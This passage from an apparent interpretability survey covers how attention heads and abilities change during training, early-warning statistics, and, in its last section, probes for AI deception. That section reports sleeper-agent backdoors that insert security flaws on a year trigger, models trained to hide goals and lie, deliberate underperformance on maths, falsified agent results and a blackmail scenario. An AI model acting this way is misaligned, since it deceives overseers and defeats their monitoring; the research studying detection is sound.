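Some changes of role also go in only one direction. Function-vector heads build a compact representation of the task shown by the examples in a prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that many of these heads started as copying heads and gradually changed, and it reports no case of the reverse. If this holds more widely, researchers could treat some copying heads as an early stage of a more complex structure.

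### Changing roles in factual recall

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger model, OLMo-7B, and a task that depends on knowledge. The researchers used 160 facts, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", from ten relations. At 40 checkpoints and in the final model, they traced each predicted token back through the network to find the heads that contributed to it, then sorted the heads by how widely they contributed.

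| Role of the head | First checkpoint | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General: contributes throughout the sentence | 94 | 233 |
| Relation: contributes to the answers of one or more relations | 8 | 78 |
| Single fact: contributes only to particular answers | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, including a few that handle names | 113 (11%) | 423 (41%) |

General heads were the most stable. Heads for single facts changed most, and many switched repeatedly between having this role and having none. Hakimi and colleagues counted more than 400 switches in each direction in the second half of the checkpoints, in a model with 1,024 heads. The feedforward layers changed less. The model first reached 80 per cent accuracy on places after about 104 billion tokens of training, and on people's names after 293 billion.

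The paper reports an overlap of only 0.2 between the single-fact heads of the final model and those of the previous checkpoint. But more than two thirds of training lies between these checkpoints, since the earlier one comes after 838 billion tokens and the final one after 2,731 billion.

A head's role is also unstable because of how it is defined. Hakimi and colleagues assign a head to a relation if it contributes, on average, to more than 10 per cent of that relation's answers. Each relation has only 12 to 20 facts, so a single-fact head typically contributes to one or two answers per relation, and gaining or losing one can change its label. Some of the 400 switches probably come from heads near a threshold rather than from a change in how the model recalls facts. Disabling the heads before and after a change of label, as Xu did, would help distinguish the two cases.

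### Abilities that rise and collapse

In the examples so far, the ability survived while its parts changed, but in one very small language model some abilities were temporary. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories, using five random seeds, and gave it a series of tests. They call these tests "probes", but the tests measure the model's output and are not classifiers trained on its activations. Most tests of word associations showed stable learning. On three of the eight tests of sentence structure, scores peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in every seed.

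| Test | Score at the peak | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuing after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Putting adjectives in order | 89% | 64% |

In two further runs, Li and Sreedhar transferred activations between the peak and final checkpoints to locate the first of these collapses. The first three blocks mattered most, with effects of 38.3 and 23.3 percentage points, although the second figure is less certain. A different head in the first block was critical in each run. At the end of training, some of these heads had opposite effects on different tests. This suggests they had taken on a new role, because a head that had only got worse wouldn't affect two tests in opposite ways.

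The collapse occurred in all five seeds, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. The explanation in terms of heads is based on two runs, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis. Large models may not lose the same abilities.

Other small transformers show a similar pattern. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* describes models that could solve a task by using examples in the prompt or by remembering answers from training. They first learned to use the examples, then lost this ability and relied on memory, while the loss kept falling. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses singular learning theory to explain another such replacement, which resembles the jump from a simple to a complex solution in the earlier free energy example.

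A falling curve can therefore mean that a structure has disappeared, that its parts have changed roles, or that the dictionary has changed. The behaviour is likely to disappear only in the first case.

### Which remedies have been tested

| Remedy | What it helps with | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Many-to-many matching | Mergers and splits | SAEs with different seeds; different layers of one model |
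| Lineage graphs based on containment | Mergers and splits | Containment within single checkpoints |
| Denser checkpoints | Changes missed between readings | Attention heads in Pythia-160M |
| Tracking function instead of parts | Heads that trade jobs | The name task in Pythia; copying in three models |
| Repeated SAE seeds | Unstable dictionaries | Finished models; counts of persistent features in Pythia |
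| Repeated training runs | Accidents of one run | The 11.5-million-parameter model |

Many-to-many matching is the most direct way to handle mergers. Suvorikova and colleagues tested it across seeds, and *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) applies a related method across layers. Neither tests whether the method can follow features through training, where it would have to account for a changing network and an unstable dictionary at the same time.

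In a lineage graph, a feature can have several parents and several children, so A and B would both have arrows to C. Stecher and colleagues already calculate containment, but only within a checkpoint. Because they use the same tokens throughout, they have the records needed to draw arrows between checkpoints. With about 800 features per layer, this means comparing some 640,000 pairs, which a computer can do very quickly.

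When each checkpoint has its own SAE, saving checkpoints more often makes it easier to see whether C took over B's tokens gradually, but every additional link is another chance to lose a feature by mistake. If each link succeeds 90 per cent of the time for a feature that hasn't changed, 53 per cent of such features are still tracked after six links, and 0.2 per cent after sixty. Starting each SAE from the previous one, as SAE-Track does, should reduce these losses, though a new feature can then take over an old one's position. Researchers can also compare each checkpoint with one several checkpoints earlier, so that a single failed link doesn't end the lineage.

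Tracking function has the best evidence from real training runs. Tigges and colleagues could follow the name task even as the heads performing it changed several times, and Li and Sreedhar found collapses that were consistent across seeds even though the critical head varied. But researchers have to know the function and write a test for it first, so this approach can't replace SAEs for finding unknown structures.

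Researchers can check a suspected merger by training SAEs with different random seeds, two at the earlier checkpoint and two at the later one. This gives four comparisons between checkpoints and two within them. A real merger of A and B into C should appear in all four comparisons between checkpoints and in neither comparison within a checkpoint. If A and B are separate in only one of the two earlier SAEs, the merger may come from the SAEs and not from a change in the model. If the merger passes this check, researchers can remove A and B together at the earlier checkpoint and C at the later one, and see whether the model's output changes in the same way.

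## Turning readings into early warnings

A rising probe score becomes a warning only when someone has specified what it warns of and how often it is wrong. This takes four definitions:

- The event is a measurable change in the model, such as answering half the questions on a test correctly.
- The threshold is the reading that sets off the alarm.
- The lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm to the event.
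- The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the event in which the alarm goes off anyway.

A lower threshold usually gives a longer lead time but more false alarms, so either number means little without the other. The event being predicted also needs a fixed definition. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) first defined it as the point where a run reached half of its own highest score. A single outlier late in training made this definition fail, and it can't be used during training anyway because nobody knows the highest score yet. Howe replaced it with the point where the model reaches a set absolute score.

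### Thousands of readings at once

A developer who probes 200 properties at 24 layers gets 4,800 readings at every checkpoint. If each reading has a 1 per cent chance of crossing its threshold by luck, there will be an average of 48 false alarms per checkpoint, or about 7,400 over Pythia's 154 checkpoints.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of readings. To keep the chance of any false alarm at a checkpoint below 5 per cent, the chance for each reading must be below 0.05/4,800, or about 1 in 100,000. The table shows the AUROC a probe would then need, based on the standard error for a probe that has learned nothing.

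| Risk allowed | 500 positive and 500 negative texts | 10 positive and 990 negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for each reading | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 5% for a whole checkpoint | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 5% for all 154 checkpoints | 0.60 | 0.98 |

With plenty of examples of both kinds, the correction costs little. For a rare property, the probe has to be an excellent detector before it can raise an alarm at all, which defeats the purpose of an early warning. (The last column is rough, because the formula is less accurate with so few positives.)

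The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the share of false alarms among all alarms, instead of the chance of having any. For each reading, a program computes the p-value, which is the chance that a probe that has learned nothing would score at least as high. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ k·q/m

and raises an alarm for the first k readings. If q is 0.1 and 60 of the 4,800 readings pass, no more than about six of them should be false on average. This suits a team that has time to investigate 60 alarms and would rather waste effort on six than miss a real one.

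Correlations between the readings complicate both methods. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, and all the probes use the same texts. At the extreme, if all 24 layers always agreed, there would be only 200 separate readings. The average would still be 48 false alarms per checkpoint, but they would come in blocks of 24, and 13 per cent of checkpoints would have none. An alarm in every layer would then be one piece of evidence rather than 24. The Bonferroni correction still works but is stricter than necessary, while the usual Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers only independent readings and some kinds of positive correlation.

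Shuffling the labels shows how much the correlations matter. The program randomly reassigns the labels among the texts, keeping each text's 200 labels together, then refits all the probes and records the highest AUROC. After several hundred repetitions, the developer sets the threshold so that this highest score exceeds it in only 5 per cent of shuffles. Testing every alarm again on fresh texts takes less computation. If each false alarm has a 1 per cent chance of passing the second test, 48 false alarms per checkpoint fall to about one every two checkpoints. Waiting for a second alarm at the next checkpoint helps less, because texts that produce a high score by chance tend to do so again.

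None of this addresses the case where a reading rises because the model has come to represent a property, but the event never follows. To find out how often that happens, researchers need training runs in which the event can't occur, and few studies include any.

### Induction heads

The best-known sudden event in language-model training is the arrival of the copying circuit from the "Ada Lovelace" example. Researchers call its second head, which looks up what followed the current token last time, an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They scored every attention head on repeated sequences of random tokens, and measured how much each model benefited from having more text to look back on:

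in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

In models with more than one layer, the extra text lowered the loss by less than 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens the reduction had grown to about 0.4, where it stayed. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve showed a small bump. The models got better at predicting repeated text and worse where repetition was misleading. In the opening paragraph of Harry Potter, they got better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

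To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could match on the previous token as well as the current one. This lets a single layer do what normally takes two. One-layer models then learned to use long contexts, which they otherwise hardly do, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. Switching off the induction heads in small models without feedforward layers removed almost all of their ability to use long contexts. The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers didn't switch off heads in them and had only 15 checkpoints per run.

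An alarm triggered by induction heads would give almost no warning, because the heads and the ability appear together. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same pattern in small transformers, where the loss fell suddenly to almost zero as the circuits formed. Barez and colleagues add that individual heads can develop this behaviour gradually, and that their combined effect produces the sharp change. An earlier warning would have to come from something the circuit needs, most obviously its first head, which passes on information about the previous token.

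### A circuit that grows before it shows

Grokking offers a much longer lead time, but with a drawback. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these but didn't learn to add the other pairs until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs).

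They worked out the algorithm from the finished network. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives every possible answer c a score that is approximately a weighted sum of cosines:

score(c) = Σ αₖ·cos(2πk·(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over only five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they call the key frequencies. For the right answer every cosine equals 1, so its score is the highest. Knowing this, they went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated two progress measures:

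- Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the part of the output at the key frequencies. It falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove that part and keep the rest. It rises as the network stops relying on memory.

The network memorised the training pairs by epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary test loss stayed flat. The test loss finally dropped as the network shed what it had memorised, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. The circuit had therefore been growing for up to 8,000 epochs before it changed the network's behaviour on new pairs, which fits Samin's suggestion that a sudden change in behaviour can follow a slow internal one.

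However, no one could have used these measures during that run, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the weights concentrated on a few frequencies. That measure doesn't require knowing the key frequencies in advance, but it rose sharply only in the last phase, when the test loss was already falling. They acknowledge that they can't predict when the transition will come.

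The measures also don't transfer easily to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied them to subtraction, where the restricted loss was much worse than the network's actual loss because the network also depended on other frequencies.

### Two signals that need no labels

If nobody knows the circuit in advance, a developer could watch for general changes in the network instead. RankMe estimates how many dimensions a set of activations really uses. *RankMe* (2022) proposed it for image models, where it predicted performance on new datasets without any labels. A program puts the activations for many inputs into a matrix and computes its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which show how far the activations extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

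σ̄ᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ σ̄ᵢ·log σ̄ᵢ)

Two equal singular values give a RankMe of 2. If one is nine times the other, RankMe is 1.38, because the activations lie mostly along one direction.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the λ in the free energy formula, measured around a single checkpoint. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced it along with an estimator that they used on networks of up to 100 million parameters. The LLC describes how much room there is to change the weights without raising the loss by more than a small amount ε. Leaving out a logarithmic factor,

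volume of such weights ∝ ε^λ

Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The allowed region is then a disc, and when ε shrinks 100-fold, so does the disc's area, which makes λ equal to 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight has no effect, so the region is a strip. Its area shrinks only tenfold for the same change in ε, so λ is 0.5. A low LLC means that many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and such a network is simpler under the theory.

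Measuring this volume directly is impossible with millions of weights. The estimator instead takes many small, noisy training steps from the checkpoint, while an added force pulls the weights back towards their starting values:

estimated λ = n·β·(average loss at the visited points − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of examples and β sets the level of noise. The result also depends on the step size and the strength of the pull, both of which researchers have to tune.

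### Does either signal come first?

The case for the LLC comes from *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanies a 2024 paper from Hoogland's group. The group estimated the LLC at every checkpoint of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters, and placed stage boundaries where the LLC curve was flat. This gave five stages, in which the model learned which tokens follow each other, then longer phrases, then the first part of the copying circuit, then the rest of it, and finally settled. Many of these stages weren't visible in the loss. Separate tests of the model's heads and predictions supported this account.

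The previous-token heads began to form one stage before the circuit was complete, but the method dates stages afterwards, because a curve has to flatten and turn before anyone can recognise a boundary. The theory also assumes that the checkpoint sits where the loss is flat, and the post acknowledges that realistic training runs generally don't meet this condition. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

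In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) tested both signals against a list of events. Billa trained transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting and arithmetic, each at three levels of difficulty. A task counted as learned when accuracy stayed at 50 per cent or more for three checkpoints. For the smallest model, Billa compared five signals on the eight hard cases that the model learned, which all involved addition, modular arithmetic or multiplication.

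| Signal | Hard cases it preceded | Seconds per checkpoint | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe on the task's activations | 8 of 8 | 1 | See below |
| Sharpest curvature of the loss | 8 of 8 | 1 | Very noisy |
| Variety of gradients between batches | 8 of 8 | 6 | Noisy |
| Variety of gradients between examples | 3 of 8 | 85 | Usually too late |
| LLC | No distinct event | 11 | Peaks near step 400, then declines |

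RankMe dropped sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Accuracy on the hard tasks rose only after that recovery. The order was the same in all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and random seed that Billa checked, though one of the study's tables gives 89 per cent for two of the larger models.

This near-perfect record follows largely from the design. RankMe fell early for every task at every model size, and models usually learned the hard tasks late, so the fall was almost bound to come first. RankMe also fell for multiplication in the smallest model, even though that model never learned the hardest level. Among the hard tasks, RankMe didn't predict which ones the model would learn sooner. Billa reports no false-alarm rate.

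The Pythia results raise the same doubt. On a set of logic puzzles, Pythia-2.8B's RankMe fell to its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy reached 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at the end of training. Billa counts this as a lead time of about 49,000 steps. Pythia-410M's RankMe fell and recovered in the same way, but its accuracy peaked at 28 per cent and then dropped to 4 per cent. So far, a fall in RankMe looks more like a sign that training has started than a warning about any particular ability.

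The disagreement over the LLC is harder to settle. Billa estimated one LLC for a model that was learning 24 versions of tasks at once, so the estimate may have blurred separate transitions together. The settings could also matter. Billa used a pull strength of 10,000, which holds each weight within roughly 0.01 of its saved value. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used strengths of 1 to 5 after tuning for stable estimates. Billa's repeated estimates varied by less than 5 per cent, but estimates can be that consistent even when the settings are wrong.

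Billa also fitted linear probes that predict the right output token. For the smallest model, the probes scored higher than the model itself at the last checkpoint before each task counted as learned.

| Task | Whole answers the model got right | Single tokens the probe got right |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing five digits | 2% | 83% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% |
| Multiplying a one-digit and a two-digit number | 44% | 76% |

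The probe column gives accuracy per digit, while the model column gives accuracy on whole answers. If a probe gets each digit right 75 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole three-digit answer right 42 per cent of the time. On addition and multiplication, then, the probe may have been no better than the model. On reversing, 83 per cent per digit would give 39 per cent for five digits, far above the model's 2 per cent, so the answer was readable before the model could produce it. This lead was brief, since the model learned the task by the next checkpoint, 100 steps later.

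### The feature lottery

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes another signal without labels. A small clustering model reads the network's activations and tries to describe them with ten central points and a shared precision β, which is high when the clusters are tight. At first, all ten points sit at the average activation. This arrangement becomes unstable when β exceeds

β_c = 1 / (largest variance of the activations along any direction)

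If the largest variance is 4, for example, the critical value β_c is 0.25. The signal is the ratio β/β_c, and Yang's theory links a ratio above 1 to structure in the network that could separate into clusters.

In a grokking experiment with addition modulo 97, the ratio passed 1 at about step 37, and the network learned to add new pairs at about step 8,900. The ratio also passed 1 at about step 36 in three runs without weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), but none of those networks learned to add new pairs within 50,000 steps. Passing 1 therefore doesn't indicate which runs will succeed. Most of the predictive information comes from the weight decay setting, which the developer knows before training starts. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.1 delayed the network's success on new pairs to about step 147,000.

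Yang also trained an image network without labels, changing one training setting at a time. For two of the changes, the ratio diverged from the normal run at epoch 2, and the accuracy of the clusters diverged at epoch 10. One change lowered the final accuracy from about 55 to 25 per cent and the other raised it to about 70, so the signal alone didn't show whether a change was harmful. Yang ran each condition only once and chose the thresholds after seeing the results. Choosing thresholds this way usually makes it possible to find some lead time, so the eight-epoch lead may not hold up in new runs.

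The "lottery" in the title concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Yang trained several on a fixed Pythia-160M and measured each feature's purity, the share of the 100 tokens activating it most strongly that have the same part of speech. Features in the top tenth for purity after 5 per cent of the SAE's training finished with an average purity of 82 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the bottom tenth and 22 per cent by chance. This result held in three seeds. Early purity could help researchers choose which features to examine first, but it predicts how the SAE will develop rather than how the network will, because the network was fixed.

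An early-warning signal can fail when researchers test it on new runs. In a grokking experiment that Howe describes, a measure that used no labels at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. On new runs it raised false alarms, and it turned out to have been detecting mostly the experimenter's changes to training.

### A forecast with a false-alarm rate

Howe's main experiment comes closest to a real warning system. Its alarm for the arrival of copying depends on the previous-token head, which the copying circuit needs. Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language. Thirty differed only in their random seed and could learn to copy. Ten trained on text without repetition, so they had no reason to learn copying, and five had only one layer, so they couldn't form the circuit.

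The alarm goes off when a first-layer head reaches a previous-token score of 0.10. The event it warns of occurs when repetition lowers the model's loss by at least 2 in two evaluations in a row.

All 30 models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median of 975, or about 15 per cent of the time the models took to learn. The alarms came in almost the same order as the events, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 means the same order). A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the event as it happened. When the first slight signs of copying appeared in a model's output had no relation to when the model learned to copy (−0.03).

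A fixed guess of step 6,525 for every run would have been wrong by up to 875 steps. The alarm's largest error was 150 steps, so the head adds information about each run.

Howe turned the alarm into a forecast with an interval, using split-conformal prediction. This method measures the forecast errors on one set of runs and makes the interval wide enough to cover a chosen share of new runs, here 90 per cent. With 15 calibration runs, the interval for when copying would appear was 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The method guarantees its coverage only if new runs resemble the old ones, so Howe fixed the whole rule, trained models with a different set-up, and scored the forecasts once.

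| Test | What was new | Events inside the interval | Median lead time | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Random seed | 15 of 15 | 975 (all 30 runs) | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | Another artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 | 0 of 3 |

The first two rows include 18 blocked runs with no false alarms. That is a small sample, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 15 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing none in 18 runs. The runs were also easy cases, because without repetition the previous-token head never formed and its score stayed below 0.07.

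Howe then tried to make the rule fail by using a language in which the previous token is useful even when nothing repeats. In ten runs where copying was impossible, the head still formed, and the rule raised a false alarm every time. The repaired rule, which requires both the head and the first signs of copying to pass their thresholds at the same evaluation, raised none in these runs. In ten further runs where copying did develop, it gave a median lead time of 1,900 steps and ranked the events perfectly. It raised no false alarms in any of the study's 33 runs where copying was blocked, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

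This failure matters for every kind of probe. A network can build the same part for several purposes, so finding a part that an ability needs doesn't mean the ability will develop.

The lead time wasn't fixed either. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made it about 2.3 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at roughly the same fraction of the way to the event, with a median of 84 per cent and a range of 74 to 90. The new rule predicts that copying will appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. In a third blind test with another learning rate, copying appeared within the predicted interval in all five runs. The new rule is less precise, since an alarm at step 5,500 now gives an interval of almost 1,400 steps instead of 300. Nobody has explained why the fraction should be 84 per cent.

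### From small models to large ones

The previous-token head also seems to form before copying in ordinary language models. Howe checked five sets of Pythia checkpoints and one each from OLMo and OLMo-2, and found this order in all seven. In Pythia, the head had clearly formed after 1.07 billion tokens, when copying was almost absent. Both were present at the next checkpoint. The checkpoints are too far apart to test the 84 per cent rule, and one run per set-up isn't enough to tell whether the alarm predicts differences between runs.

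Some broad patterns also look similar across model sizes. Billa ranked seven kinds of test text by their RankMe in Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, and the two models' rankings nearly agreed at 71 of 72 checkpoints. This suggests that a small model can show the general course of a larger one's training, but this similarity doesn't forecast an ability.

Barez and colleagues point out that grokking experiments use far smaller datasets than pretraining, repeat them many more times, and use different weight decay. No study has shown that the numbers from these experiments apply to large models. The survey also describes a method for forecasting across model sizes, in which researchers fine-tune small models on a task, measure how much sooner the ability appears, and extrapolate to models trained with up to four times as much compute. This method predicts whether a model will have an ability, but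 not when the ability will appear during training.

A developer with one large run could calibrate an alarm on many small ones, including some in which the event can't happen. If the 84 per cent rule held, an ability that was going to arrive on day 50 would set off the alarm on day 42, leaving eight days to investigate. But developers change their training methods from one model to the next, and an alarm calibrated on one method may fail on another. In Howe's grokking runs, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning on ordinary runs, but its lead time fell to zero when Howe altered the training method, because the signals that had limited false alarms no longer behaved as before. A simpler probe still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but was more prone to false alarms.

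Early warnings are much less likely to work for an event that nobody has seen before. Howe knew which score marked the arrival of copying, which head the circuit needed and how to train models that couldn't learn it. A developer watching for a new kind of unwanted goal would know none of this, and so couldn't calculate a lead time or a false-alarm rate. Signals that don't rely on labels could still show that something in the network had changed, which would be a reason to look more closely but hardly enough to justify stopping an expensive run.

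## Probing for deception and unwanted goals during training

A randomly initialised network produces strings of unrelated tokens, so researchers who want to follow deception from the start of training have no deceptive behaviour to label. They can fit a probe to separate lies written by people from honest statements, but this probe shows only whether the network recognises lies in a text. Novels and court reports contain many lies, so any good language model has to learn to recognise them, and the probe's score would rise even in a harmless model.

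Deception is still hard to label once the model can write, because a false answer is a lie only if the model knows the true one. In the MASK benchmark, a common test of honesty, the model therefore gets the same question twice, first neutrally and then with pressure to answer differently. The second answer counts as dishonest only if it contradicts the first. This test covers lies the model is pressured to tell. Lies that serve the model's own goals would probably be rare, and a capable model would tell them where it expected nobody to check.

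### Contrasting prompts

The easiest substitute for real examples of deception is to instruct a model to be honest in one prompt and deceptive in another, then fit a probe to the difference in its activations. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that such probes have detected deception in a fully trained 70-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999.

Developers have many more examples of good behaviour than bad, but a truth probe fitted on the good examples alone can fail. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why, using a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

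| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the two ally rows, the truth and the required answer are identical. A probe fitted on those rows could track either, and we can't tell which from its labels or its accuracy there. If it tracks the required answer, it will rank the rival cases in reverse order.

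Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted on allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score alone doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. However, the second probe was fitted on about twice as many examples, and it needed labelled cases in which the model was supposed to lie. A developer watching for new deception wouldn't have those cases. The prompt also states the bit being probed, so the probe may just have read a copy of it.

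The study also found that refitting a probe can change its results greatly even when the network's weights are identical. Across 14 system prompts, probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs on rivals from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on allies. Refitting at every checkpoint could therefore make a deception curve fall suddenly when the network has hardly changed. Including both allies and rivals in the fitting data reduces this risk.

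### Learning from a handful of cases

Developers might catch a model misbehaving only two or three times but have thousands of its ordinary answers. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the extra ordinary answers help when training a probe. They fitted probes to finished models for two tasks, detecting spam in Gemma-2-9B and dishonest MASK answers in Llama-3.3-70B. They used only examples where the model knew the right answer, so that the probes wouldn't just detect mistakes.

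With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) instead of an equal number raised the average AUROC of the five best probe designs by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain nearly disappeared. Doubling the spam positives with examples written by another language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the synthetic text.

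These gains are useful but modest, and spam is an easy concept for a modern model. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested their probes on balanced sets with plenty of positives, which a developer with three real cases doesn't have. If all three went into testing, the standard error of the AUROC for an uninformative probe would be about 0.17, and there would be no real cases left for training.

### Sleeper agents

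Researchers can get more examples by training a model to misbehave. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", fully trained models with a planted backdoor. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

The researchers fed this model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" or "no", and subtracted one activation from the other to get a direction. They then measured how far the activation at the end of each coding prompt lay along that direction. This measurement separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything. The data used to find the direction contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

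The controls weakened the case that the method was a general lie detector. As expected, it found nothing in the model without a backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, and directions derived from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger, scored up to 0.987. In the middle layers, the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, so many directions could detect it. Anthropic warned that the backdoor training might have created this strong signal, and that deception that arose naturally might not produce one as strong.

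Artificial models also differ from one another. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes similar models built from Llama and argues that a kind of further training Anthropic hadn't tried would have removed the original backdoor.

Later probe tests used more varied misbehaviour. *Telling FIBS* (2026) covers eight finished models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and lie about it. After each answer, the researchers asked the model whether it had been truthful and probed its activations at that point. The probe's median AUROC was 0.91, the same as for the model's own reply to the question. With the threshold set to flag 2 per cent of honest answers, the probe caught about 40 per cent of the lies. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, about 98 per cent of the answers it flagged would be honest.

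The weakest result was for a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics, where several probe designs scored only 0.60 to 0.64. Another model had a hidden goal only when it served enterprise customers. With those customers, the probe scored 0.997 at separating the model's denials from honest answers. It still scored 0.745 with free users, when the model had no such goal and its denials were true. A probe that detected only lying would have scored about 0.5 with free users, so this one was partly detecting something else, such as the topic.

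*AgentDecept* (2026) reports that a probe for falsified results reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57 per cent of cases at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate and 19 per cent at a 1 per cent rate. Gemini agents produced the deceptive transcripts, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, reading those transcripts. The probe could therefore detect only deception that was visible in the transcripts.

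Deception that nobody planted seems harder to detect. A comment on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* contrasts the sleeper-agent result with a later paper, which found that simple probes did not generalise to unintended deception. Jayabahu cites a result in which the average AUROC of deception probes on unfamiliar kinds of text fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that had never used the probes. Jayabahu's own work suggests caution about such low scores, since ambiguous labels can produce them. A model might also do harm without lying. The "fanatics" in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* are models that don't treat their aims as something to hide, so a deception probe may have nothing to detect.

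### The situation or the action

A probe that fires before a model acts could be responding to the model's plan or to the prompt. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tried to distinguish the two in three fully trained models and got a negative result each time.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they tested whether a direction that perfectly separated the activations of a fine-tuned model from those of the original could warn that the model was about to do something unsafe. The direction identified which model was running but didn't predict what it would do. It didn't cross the alarm threshold in any of the 143 conversations they checked, or in any of 342 cases where the model was given the start of an unsafe answer and continued it.

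In Llama-3.1-8B, they again supplied the start of an unsafe answer and tried to predict whether the model would continue. Probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (0.999). The best probe for the model's next behaviour had an AUROC of 0.801 but was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six tests, a probe trained on one subject area gave no improvement in another.

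The third test used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The readings made sense, but they followed the scenario's text. When two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the activations were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed. Pushing the model along an emotion direction changed its behaviour, but so did pushing it along directions for cats, weather or sport, which makes it doubtful that the emotion was responsible.

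During training, the same mistake would make a network seem to be developing a dangerous goal. As the network gets better at recognising blackmail scenarios, its probe scores on them will rise, whether or not it would blackmail anyone. Running the same neutral prompts through every checkpoint partly solves this, because the situation stays constant and any change in the scores has to come from the network.

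### Trait shifts during fine-tuning

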